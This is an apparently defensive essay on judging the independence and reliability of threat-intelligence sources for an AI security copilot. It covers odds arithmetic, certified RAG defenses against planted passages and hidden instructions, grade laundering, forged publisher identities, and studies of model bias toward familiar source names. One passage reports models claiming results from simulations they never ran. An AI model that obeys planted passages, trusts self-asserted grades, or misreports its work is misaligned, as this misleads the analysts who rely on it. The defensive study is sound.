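Two reports corroborate each other only if neither derives from the other and they have no common source. Suppose someone traces the five accusations in the payroll case and finds that an automated collector put the address on the open feed in March, after an infected machine contacted it. Two bloggers copied the feed. The vendor built its appendix by merging several open feeds, and the company's analyst wrote the remark in the old ticket after reading one of the blogs. All five accusations then rest on one observation of a machine that may have contacted the address for a harmless reason.

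If a company blocks an address because a collector listed it, then exports the block to a sharing group, the collector may pick up the export and renew its entry. This is circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several outlets and looks like several confirmations. It can happen without anyone being dishonest, although an attacker can also fake agreement.

A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns the definition into a test. A language model takes the sources a search agent cited for its main claim, identifies where each one's support ultimately comes from, and groups them by that "evidence root". The agent passes if its sources have at least two roots. A paraphrase shares the root of the text it paraphrases, but an analysis that adds its own verification has a separate root. Two first-hand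 accounts of the same event also have separate roots.

Even with first-hand accounts in threat intelligence, the company has to judge separately for each claim whether the sources are independent. If two vendors run the same malicious file and both see it contact an update server, they corroborate each other that the contact happened but not that the server is malicious, because both would make the same mistake for the same reason.

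*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a program that applies such a rule automatically. It borrows from Islamic scholars, who judge a report about the Prophet partly by the chain of people who passed it on. The program raises the grade of a weak claim only if a separate chain supports it, and leaves the grade unchanged if the chains share an upstream source or a family of language models. It correctly left the grade unchanged in eight control cases, and raised it in all 104 cases that used texts by different authors and publishers. The program determines independence from recorded details such as the author and upstream source, so it would presumably miss unrecorded copying.

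An analyst can check the reports for signs of unrecorded copying. Two lists that contain the same typing error, or the same forty addresses in the same order, probably have a common origin. Often the reports don't show whether there was copying, and the calculation below suggests treating them as copies in that case.

### The odds formula and the payroll case

The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply odds:

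posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A source's likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more likely the source is to make this report if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent source enters the formula once.

Suppose one in ten of the addresses that trigger this detection rule are malicious, and three of the accusations come from sources that are each right 60% of the time. Each of these sources labels 60% of malicious addresses and 40% of harmless ones as malicious, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

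The company can also check its telemetry. Suppose the payroll server contacts the address every 60 seconds throughout the night, and this pattern appears in 80% of connections to attackers' servers and 8% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio for this match is then 10.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the address is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 = 0.111 | 10% |
| One report | 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167 | 14% |
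| Three reports with separate origins | 0.111 × 1.5³ = 0.375 | 27% |
| Three reports with one origin | 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167 | 14% |
| Three reports with one origin, and the telemetry match | 0.167 × 10 = 1.67 | 63% |
| Three reports with separate origins, and the telemetry match | 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 | 79% |

Three weak sources don't prove much even when they are independent. But if the company blocks at 70%, the last two rows lead to different decisions, and they differ only in where the reports came from.

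The company will rarely be certain about the origins. Suppose there is an even chance that the three reports share one. The combined ratio is then:

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4³) = 0.408 / 0.232 = 1.76

This gives 16%, much closer to the 14% for copies than to the 27% for independent reports. Weak sources seldom agree by chance, so agreement between them is evidence of copying. Even a 10% chance of a common origin lowers the result from 27% to about 22%. Treating reports of unknown origin as copies loses little accuracy when the sources are this weak and copying is common.

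People who set the ratios can also misread "right 60% of the time." A track record usually measures how many of a source's accusations proved true. If that share is 60%, and 10% of the addresses the source considered were malicious, its ratio is 1.5 / 0.111 = 13.5, and a single report raises the probability that an address is malicious from 10% to 60%. A company will ignore good warnings if it enters 1.5 for such a source, and will block harmless addresses if it enters 13.5 for a source whose ratio is actually 1.5.

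Telemetry checks can mislead when a copilot reports only its matches. Suppose it tries ten unrelated patterns, each of which matches 80% of malicious connections and 8% of harmless ones, and reports only that one of them matched. A harmless connection will match at least one pattern 57% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for "something matched" is only about 1.8. The company should choose its checks before looking at the telemetry, or count the misses along with the matches.

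### Truth discovery and copied mistakes

The formula needs an estimate of each source's accuracy. Truth-discovery algorithms compute one from how often the sources agree, without anyone checking the facts. They first give every source equal weight and take a vote on each question. They then score each source by how often it gave the winning answer, repeat the vote with more weight on higher-scoring sources, and continue until the scores settle.

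Copying distorts this method because three copies of one feed get three votes and, since they always agree, also raise each other's scores. Some truth-discovery algorithms therefore look for copying, mainly by checking for shared mistakes. Two accurate feeds will share many true entries even if neither copies the other, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently.

Suppose an honest feed lists 30% of malicious addresses and one in 10,000 harmless ones, and a second feed copies half of its entries from the first and finds the rest at the same rates.

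| An entry already on the first feed | Chance that an independent feed lists it | Chance that the copier lists it | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious address | 30% | 65% | 2.2 |
| Harmless address | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 11 shared true entries. Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence. On the same figures, a second listing from an independent feed multiplies the odds that an address is malicious by 30% / 0.01% = 3,000, while one from the copier multiplies them by 65% / 50% = 1.3.

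Two honest feeds can make the same mistake independently. For example, both may list an update server because many infected machines contact it. The algorithm should therefore give more weight to odd mistakes, such as an address with two digits swapped. It also needs enough settled cases to identify mistakes, and a company has few settled cases for attackers' servers.

#### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply truth discovery to retrieval in a system called RA-RAG. It searches each source separately and has a language model answer from that source alone. A filter replaces any answer that the retrieved text doesn't support with "I don't know", and another model groups answers that mean the same thing. The system estimates reliability on a set of practice questions by repeating two calculations:

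1. For each question, choose the answer with the highest total weight.
2. Set each source's reliability w to the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, ignoring "I don't know", and set its weight to N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.

With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.5 gives 3.5, so one source at 0.9 narrowly outweighs two at 0.5. For a new question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops when four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

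The researchers built nine artificial sources, some giving true information 90% of the time and the others 10%. These are the shares of general-knowledge questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

| Bad sources out of nine | Plain majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
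| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that knew each source's true reliability, even with seven bad sources. This worked because each bad source picked its wrong answer at random from nine possibilities, so the bad sources contradicted one another while the good ones agreed. Hwang and colleagues generated every source independently, so they did not test what happens when sources copy one another.

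The question "is this address malicious?" has only two answers, so all the sources that get it wrong give the same answer. If seven of nine sources gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, they would usually win the vote and the system would rate them as reliable.

The team also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. For two politicians, the estimates were 0.175 and 0.539, compared with 0.165 and 0.606 from fact-checkers' verdicts. Google News presumably carried articles about those verdicts, so part of the match may be circular. For a social media account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure 0.738. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy of this estimate to the lack of other coverage of recent events. A threat researcher who publishes first would have the same problem. The team also warns that the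 method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to cross-check, and that it would react too slowly to a hacked account.

### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can change how it treats the other nine. Several defences prevent this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately. A program then combines the answers.

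Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, use a plain vote for multiple-choice questions. For short written answers, the program extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the ones that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. Each passage can add at most one to a keyword's count, so repeating a word inside a planted passage doesn't help the attacker.

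The method's guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes. If k′ planted passages push out k′ genuine ones, the vote is safe as long as the winning answer leads by more than k′ among the genuine passages that remain. With one planted passage in ten, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer ones. With five in ten, they couldn't guarantee a correct answer to any question. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are small models and now old.

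*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting votes. The model answers from each document, and a second model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other. The program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and settles ties in favour of the documents that the search engine ranked higher. In one test on current affairs, hidden instructions in the top document of ten reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77% to 49% without the defence and from 76% to 70% with it.

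*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of, say, three texts and turns each group into a list of numbers. It finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups and gives the model a summary of the group at its centre. On one set of questions, with 20% of the texts poisoned, the system answered 71% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. The method guarantees a limit on how far planted texts can move the summary, but it does not guarantee that the answer is true. "Malicious" and "not malicious" may produce very similar lists of numbers, so a small shift could still matter.

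| Method | Planted passages covered, out of ten | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on separate answers | 4 at most | All the remaining genuine passages lead to the right answer |
| Largest set without contradictions | 2, or 4 with a perfect contradiction detector | Limited detector errors; the figure of 2 strictly applies only to large sets of documents |
| Clusters of three-text groups | 1 | Most of the 120 possible groups contain no planted text |

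With two planted texts in ten, only 56 of the 120 groups are clean, so the last method loses its majority. A system can still work when its guarantee no longer applies. In a larger test, a version of the contradiction method that samples documents by rank still worked fairly well with up to 40% of the documents planted, when all the planted ones were at the bottom of the ranking.

These limits would be generous for a popular subject, but there may be only three documents about a new attacker's server. The methods also count passages, not origins, so copies of one mistake can break them even without an attack. In the payroll case, the five accusations agree with one another and contradict the supplier's contract, so the program would keep them as the largest set without a contradiction and throw out the contract. If it first merged the five into one, each side would have a single document,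 and a tie-break based on source grades would favour the contract. A copilot should therefore group texts by origin before it uses any of these defences.

### A rule that asks for more when a mistake would do more harm

The blocking rule for early warnings also gives a threshold for any other action. If W is the harm of acting wrongly and H is the harm that acting on a true accusation prevents, the company should act when:

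p > W / (W + H)

The table uses invented losses, measured in hours of work. It also includes a minimum number of origins because every likelihood ratio is partly a guess, and one source with a badly overestimated ratio could otherwise push the probability past any threshold alone.

| Action | H | W | Probability needed | Origins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a case for an analyst | 300 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 1 |
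| Propose a block for an ordinary laptop | 200 | 40 | 17% | 1 |
| Propose a block for the payroll server | 300 | 700 | 70% | 2 |
| Export the address to partners as malicious | 100 | 900 | 90% | 3 |

Written as pseudocode, the rule is:

```
decide(address, action):
    accusations = reports that accuse this address
    replace each accusation with its origin, where known
    drop every source graded D, E or F
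    count each known origin once
    if no known origin remains:
        treat all accusations of unknown origin as one origin,
        with the grade of the best of them

    odds = prior odds
    for each origin:
        odds = odds × its likelihood ratio
    for each telemetry check chosen in advance:
        odds = odds × the ratio for a match or a miss
    p = odds / (1 + odds)

    n = number of origins, plus 1 if telemetry matched
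    limit = highest tier limit among the origins
    if n ≥ 2 and limit is Alert: limit = Propose

    W = harm if the action is wrong
    H = harm prevented if the accusation is true
    needed = 1 if W < 100 hours
             2 if W is 100 to 800 hours
             3 if W > 800 hours

    if p > W / (W + H) and n ≥ needed and limit covers action:
        allow the action
    else:
        consider the next milder action
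        list the evidence that is missing
```

In the payroll case, suppose nobody has yet traced the accusations. The program drops the open feed and the two blogs, which are all graded F. The vendor's appendix and the old ticket are both graded C and of unknown origin, so they count as one origin with a ratio of 1.5. Adding the telemetry match brings the probability to 63% and the number of origins to two. That isn't enough to propose the block, so the copilot opens a case and suggests asking the vendor how it knows.

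Suppose the vendor replies that its own researchers found attack software on the machine. The vendor is now a known origin graded B, and the company puts its ratio at 4. The ticket's remark no longer counts, because the analyst may have got it from the vendor. The odds are 0.111 × 4 × 10 = 4.44, or 82%, so the copilot can propose the block. The tier table would have allowed this on the vendor's report alone, but a wrong block would do enough harm that the telemetry match is also required. The copilot still can't export the address, so the company won't start another round of circular reporting.

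Evidence of innocence has a likelihood ratio below 1. If the supplier's contract lists the address and the company assigns that evidence a ratio of 0.05, the probability falls from 82% to 18%. Some probability remains because attackers can also break into a supplier's server. The rule against closing an alert because of an outside text still applies.

### True warnings that nobody repeats

Any rule that requires a second origin will delay some true warnings. Vendors' reports overlap so little that a true accusation from one vendor may never appear in another vendor's reports.

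The company should look for the second piece of evidence itself. Suppose the probability is 63% and each hour of leaking does damage equal to 10 hours of work. A one-hour call to the hosting provider then loses about 6 hours of work on average, while a wrong block would lose an average of 262, so the call is worth making. But the damage continues if nobody answers, so the request for evidence needs a deadline and a named person who must decide what to do once the deadline passes.

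A milder action can reduce the damage in the meantime. The company might let the payroll server keep contacting the address but cap the data it sends at what a normal payroll run needs. If a wrong cap would waste only 30 hours and a correct one would prevent 250 hours of damage, the threshold falls to 11%. The single C-graded origin, at 14%, is then enough, provided the company allows proposals at C for its most sensitive servers.

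The absence of a report can also be evidence, but it is usually weak. Suppose a vendor lists 3% of malicious addresses and almost no harmless ones. If it doesn't list an address, the likelihood ratio for that address being malicious is 0.97 / 1.00 = 0.97. If ten such vendors, all independent, didn't list the address, the probability that it is malicious would fall only from 14% to 11%.

Silence is much stronger evidence when it comes from a source that should have noticed. If a sensor detects an attack program 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. This applies only if the sensor was working and covered the right machine and period. If someone deleted the logs, an empty search has a ratio of about 1. RA-RAG leaves out every source that answers "I don't know", which prevents it from counting missing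 data as evidence but also discards the information in the silence of a source that should have noticed.

### Why a program should do the multiplication

A model could read the reports and do the whole calculation itself. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how well models update probabilities. In one test, they invented problems about classifying proteins, gave the models every probability needed to solve them, and compared the models' answers with the exact ones.

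After a series of experiments, models without reasoning gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program using exact updates did. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than the program when it had no code tool, and models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the program. The researchers conclude that strict outside controls on how models update their beliefs may no longer be necessary.

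This is good evidence that models can do the arithmetic, but there are other reasons to keep it in a program. Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of related events. When the questions came in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios in nearly every test. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only 10% of scenarios. A copilot handles alerts in many separate sessions, so two analysts could get incompatible answers from the same evidence. The reasoning models also typically spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which would be expensive over tens of thousands of alerts a day.

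The protein problems also gave the models the information that is hardest to get in security work. The models knew how likely each result was under each hypothesis, and they didn't have to work out whether one result was a copy of another. If two blogs copied the same feed and a copilot gives each its own likelihood ratio, the answer will be wrong even if the multiplication is correct. A model can help by suggesting where a report came from and pointing to the passage that shows it, but a program or an analyst should check the suggestion before it changes the count.

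Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of the current probabilities, so they stay consistent across conversations and people can inspect them. For a copilot, that record should list the prior, each origin, its ratio and who set it. If the vendor later withdraws its report on 203.0.113.40, the program can remove the ratio of 4 and recalculate. The probability drops from 82% to 53%, below the threshold for the payroll server, so the company knows it should review the block.

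## How weak claims acquire strong grades, and how sources are impersonated

The tier table, the check in code and the corroboration rule all look up a grade and act on it, so they go wrong if the grade belongs to someone other than the author of the claim. In grade laundering, a weak claim acquires a strong grade by passing through a better-graded source. Honest people and careless software can cause this without an attacker. An attacker can get the same result by writing a grade into a document or publishing under a trusted name.

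Suppose a day-old blog accuses 203.0.113.40 in the payroll case. The accusation should be graded F6, so the copilot may only mention it. The table shows five ways such an accusation could arrive with an A or a B, which would normally let the copilot propose a block.

| Route | What happens | Grade the copilot sees | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A vendor graded B repeats the blog's claim in its weekly round-up | B3 | Link to the original claim |
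| Aggregation | A service that merges many feeds lists the address, and the company has given the whole service a B | B3 | A grade for each original author |
| Stored summary | The copilot saves "203.0.113.40: attack server" among the company's own findings | A3 | Inheritance of the lowest grade |
| Self-asserted grade | The post contains the words "reliability A, confirmed by two agencies" | A1 | Grades outside the text, which only the system can set |
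| Impersonation or takeover | An attacker makes the accusation under an agency's name or from its account | A3 | Signatures, authenticated feeds and re-grading |

### Curveball

American intelligence agencies laundered a claim in much this way before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, told a false story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed his account to the Defense HUMINT Service, part of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which began circulating it in early 2000. Translation had already "led to some misunderstandings", according to a Senate report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004). In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council. Prados notes in *The CURVEBALL Affair* that a key part of the case rested on the direct knowledge of this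 single agent.

Nobody in the American chain had properly graded the source. The Defense HUMINT Service made no attempt to check him and left it to analysts to judge his reports. The analysts had no access to him, so they relied on the content, which was detailed and technically plausible. On the Admiralty scale, that could justify a 3 or perhaps a 2 for the information, but the source should have been graded F. The drafters of an October 2002 intelligence estimate then called him a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". They apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word as a judgement of the man.

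A second foreign service had judged the source separately from his reporting. In April 2002 it told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported but was not convinced that he was wholly reliable.

The corroboration was just as weak. The estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about mobile laboratories, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject and two other sources one each. American intelligence had judged a fourth source a fabricator months earlier, but his claims still went into the estimate. One senior CIA officer passed on a warning about Curveball without much alarm because he assumed other reporting supported the case.

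Some of the apparent confirmation may also have been circular. The Daily Herald's *A folly to avoid repeating* retells a scene from a book by the journalist Bob Drogin, in which a CIA officer says she can validate many of Curveball's claims on the internet and a colleague replies that Curveball got them there too. The account is second-hand, but a CIA officer raised a similar objection at a meeting in December 2002. She argued that the matching details showed only that Curveball had been to a place, and that he could have learned some of them from public material.

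Better labels might not have prevented the mistake. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile trailers supposedly used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive them. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German officials claim to have warned the Americans that Curveball never saw anyone make germ weapons, but after the war they had a reason to distance themselves from him, and their service had officially stood by his reports. Still, a reader who saw an F on every report and "one main source" beside the conclusion would at least have known what to ask.

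### Keeping the original author's grade

Linking every copy to the original claim and giving it the original author's grade guards against laundering by repetition. If the vendor only repeats the blog, the claim stays at F6. If the vendor's researchers examine the server themselves, their finding is a new claim and gets the vendor's letter. The independence test then determines whether the two claims count separately.

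This rule is slightly too strict, because a careful vendor doesn't repeat everything it reads. Suppose 3% of accusations from unknown blogs are true, and the vendor repeats 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Repetition by the vendor then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that an accusation is true from 3% to about 8%. That is still far below the 67% that Samet's captains took B3 to mean, so treating the copy as an F6 is a much smaller error than treating it as the vendor's own finding.

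An aggregator causes a different problem, because its average record can hide a bad supplier. Suppose 90% of its entries come from good feeds that are right 95% of the time, and the rest come from anonymous accounts that are right 30% of the time:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

With a long enough record, the aggregator earns a B under the thresholds used earlier. Yet an anonymous entry is wrong more than twice as often as it is right, and an attacker will use the anonymous accounts. The company should therefore grade each supplier separately. If the aggregator doesn't name its suppliers, the company can grade its entries as unexplained lists, at C or below, however good the average looks.

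For each stored summary, the program should save links to the passages behind it and apply the weakest-premise rule to the passages the summary needs. It should recalculate the grade whenever someone opens the summary, because a stored grade would stay the same after the company learned that the blog was wrong.

Links have limits too. A web page can change after the copilot reads it, so the program should keep a dated copy. Many publishers don't say where they got a claim, and a model that tries to find the original source may choose the wrong one. A link also doesn't show that a summary is faithful to its source. The Germans complained partly that American officials had exaggerated what Curveball said, and a link to his reports would have helped only people who read them.

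### A research blog built to be trusted

Attackers have also invented identities and built trust in them. Weidemann (2021), writing for Google's Threat Analysis Group in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, described a months-long operation against people who study software vulnerabilities. The group attributed it to a government-backed entity in North Korea. The attackers posed as fellow researchers, with a research blog and several Twitter accounts.

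The blog was convincing partly because much of it was real. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns North Korean hackers are targeting security researchers* (2021) reports that it contained analyses of publicly known vulnerabilities and guest posts by genuine researchers who thought the site was legitimate. SC Media's *Google discloses spearphishing targeting security researchers* adds that the attackers recycled other people's work and, in at least one case, faked a successful exploit.

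The copied analyses could have earned the blog a good letter grade, just as an attacker on an open feed can earn one by copying addresses. If a program graded the site instead of each author, the guest authors' good records would have raised the grade further. Ignoring copied findings would not necessarily have removed the guest posts.

In March 2021 the same attackers set up a website for SecuriElite, a fake company that supposedly sold security tests from Turkey (Google, *Update on campaign targeting security researchers*). Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) described another campaign, probably by the same group.

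These attackers wanted to break into the researchers' computers, not to plant false threat intelligence. The case still shows that a fabricated identity can deceive specialists. Whether it would deceive a copilot depends on how names affect the copilot's model.

### What models do with a familiar name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models from six providers pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different publishers' names. The models had to choose the story with the higher journalistic standards. The researchers rotated the names and the order, so a consistent choice showed a preference for the name. Most of the larger models had strong preferences, and their preferences were largely similar.

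The team also used real articles about 3,855 events, taken from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. When the researchers swapped the publishers' names among the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably with the names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for certain publishers, and sometimes strengthened it.

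Models usually carried a publisher's reputation over to its web address and social media accounts if these resembled its name, but the reputation could disappear if they didn't. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this with deceptive identities, but they didn't test any fake accounts. If they are right, a false name that resembles the brand could earn more trust than the publisher's own abbreviated handle.

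*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in conditions closer to real use, with 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or research papers through web search. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then estimated which websites each model favoured among results that met the same requirements.

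They also compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. The model chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks) when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both were neutral.

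Results that met the same requirements could still have differed in other ways, so the team took pairs of such results and swapped the displayed sources while keeping the text fixed. They showed each version in both orders. The table gives the extra share of choices that a result gained from carrying a favoured source's name.

| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 points | 24.1 | 18.6 |
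| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3* | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

*Not statistically significant at the 1% level.

These effects look much larger than the near-zero source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found, probably in part because the tasks differed. Ashkinaze's models had to decide how far to change a numerical answer, while Song's had to choose between two equally suitable results, where even a slight preference can decide the outcome. A forged name may therefore help an attacker most when a copilot picks which of several similar reports to read or cite.

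In nine of the 11 models that Song and colleagues compared, restoring the web address alone produced over 80% of the increase in preference that came from showing the source, and restoring the source names in the text added little.

Models preferred a favoured shop more strongly when information was missing. When a user wanted a low price and the product text didn't include one, models justified choosing the favoured shop by reasoning that it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered that shop's share of choices by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points in the five models tested. The accusations against 203.0.113.40 also lack information, because they don't include how each author knows. A model might rely on the publisher's reputation instead.

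Models behave similarly when they read screenshots. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave image-reading models the same news articles under eight mastheads. They asked whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the models' scores for "yes" and "no". Changing only the masthead moved Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answer from a near-certain "yes" for the New York Times to a near-certain "no" for the National Enquirer. The ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

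The researchers then wrote two versions of each article, one with named sources and public records and one with anonymous sources and sensational wording. They compared the influence of the outlet with that of the evidence:

source-override index = |effect of the source cue| / |effect of the evidence|

A value above 1 means the cue had more influence. For the masthead it was 1.79 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and it exceeded 1 in five of the seven models tested. The badly sourced version of the article scored the equivalent of about 83% "yes" under a respected masthead, while the well-sourced version scored about 27% under a disreputable one. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model answered correctly regardless of the masthead, so it could read the evidence.

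The main question probably exaggerates the problem because it asks about the source, not whether the article's claim is true. A single instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%, which also suggests that the model's default reading of the question was part of the cause.

None of the three studies tested flagship models from late 2026 or used threat reports. A copilot should trust a national agency over a stranger, so a preference for trusted publishers isn't a fault in itself. The danger is that the model responds to a name or web address that anyone could have typed. A company can't fix this by telling the model to ignore sources, because it would lose the benefit of genuine ones.

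### Documents that state their own grade

Liao and Cao's results are more reassuring about claims inside the text. A reference to an authority within the article had an override index of only 0.03 to 0.16 across the seven models, far below the masthead's. But these references were phrases in news stories, not imitations of a copilot's labels. If a post contains "source reliability: A" in the copilot's own format, the model could find it harder to tell from a genuine label, because it receives both in one run of text.

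The company should store grades in a database outside the documents and let only the system write to it. When a feed arrives already graded, the system should keep the sender's grade in a separate field, marked as the sender's opinion, and then assign the company's own grade. It can also remove or flag any text that imitates its labels.

The false grade may still influence the model's written verdict. An author can also make the same claim in ordinary prose, and no filter will recognise every version of "two agencies have confirmed this". The program should treat that sentence as another claim by the same F-graded author, not as evidence from the agencies. The database also becomes a target, so the company should restrict who can change a letter grade and log every change.

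### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a program check a publisher's identity without relying on how a name looks. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular document. The reader's program then checks:

verify(public key, document, signature) = valid or invalid

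If anyone changes a character of the document, the signature check fails. A valid result shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this document.

A valid signature doesn't show who holds the private key. The attackers' SecuriElite website linked to a public key at the bottom of the page, as their earlier sites had. If they had signed a report with the matching private key, the signature would have been valid. Google also notes that researchers had reported being lured to the earlier blog by the key posted there. A company should therefore get a publisher's key through a separate route, such as an existing contact or a call to a known number, and record it beside the publisher's grade.

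When a company's program connects to an authenticated feed, it confirms that it has reached the real server, such as one run by a sharing group. This stops an outsider from posing as the group. But the group may deliver entries from hundreds of members, and authenticating the connection doesn't show who wrote each one. A signature on each entry does, and it stays valid when others forward the entry unchanged. If a partner adds a sentence, the original signature no longer matches, so the partner should pass on the original signed entry alongside its own signed version.

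Much of what a copilot reads has no signature. For web pages, the program can compare the exact address with a list that people have checked, and assign the publisher's letter grade only if the address matches. This is safer than letting the model recognise publishers, given its uneven results with handles. A genuine agency page at a new address would start at F until someone confirmed it. The program could also hide unverified names and addresses from the model. In Song's study, hiding them weakened the models' preferences but didn't remove them, perhaps because the content of the results still differed.

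A valid signature shows whose key signed a claim, but not whether the claim is true. If the German service had signed Curveball's reports, the signatures would have been valid even though the laboratories he described didn't exist. A vendor can sign a false claim by mistake, or someone can steal the vendor's key and sign one deliberately. A signature also stays valid after a claim goes out of date, so the program still has to check the date and whether the publisher has withdrawn the claim.

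### Re-grading after a compromise

If attackers take over a publisher, the company has to correct the grades it has already assigned. Suppose a vendor graded B announces that someone else controlled its account from 1 to 20 March. The program should then:

1. Stop accepting the old key or login.
2. Change every claim published from the account in that period to F, because nobody knows who wrote it.
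3. Follow the links to every summary, stored note and case that used one of those claims, and recalculate the grades.
4. List the blocks that no longer have enough support, so that an analyst can review them.
5. Tell partners who received any of the affected indicators.

The vendor can keep its B grade for claims from before March and for new claims signed with a new key. Some of the March claims will be genuine, so the company should keep them all until the vendor's staff can restore the genuine ones.

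Withdrawing a source's reports can be slow without links between records. The CIA began withdrawing the reports of another Iraqi source, a chemist it had found to be deceptive, in March 2003 and didn't finish until February 2004, almost a year after the war began. A program could find linked records in seconds, but it can't find copies that have lost their links or undo the effects of a block that has already stopped a payroll run. The vendor may also not know when the takeover began. If it chooses too late a date, everything the intruders published before then will keep its B grade.

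A model's learned preferences are harder to correct than a database entry. Song and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 choices between products from invented shops. After one shop's name accompanied the better product in 80% of the examples, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. A company that trains its copilot on past verdicts could create the same kind of preference for a vendor that has usually been right. If attackers then take over the vendor, changing its reliability grade to F will not remove the preference from the model's weights. Further training on balanced examples might, since it brought an existing preference for Amazon back to about 50%, but it takes longer than changing a grade, and the company has to rely on checks outside the model in the meantime.
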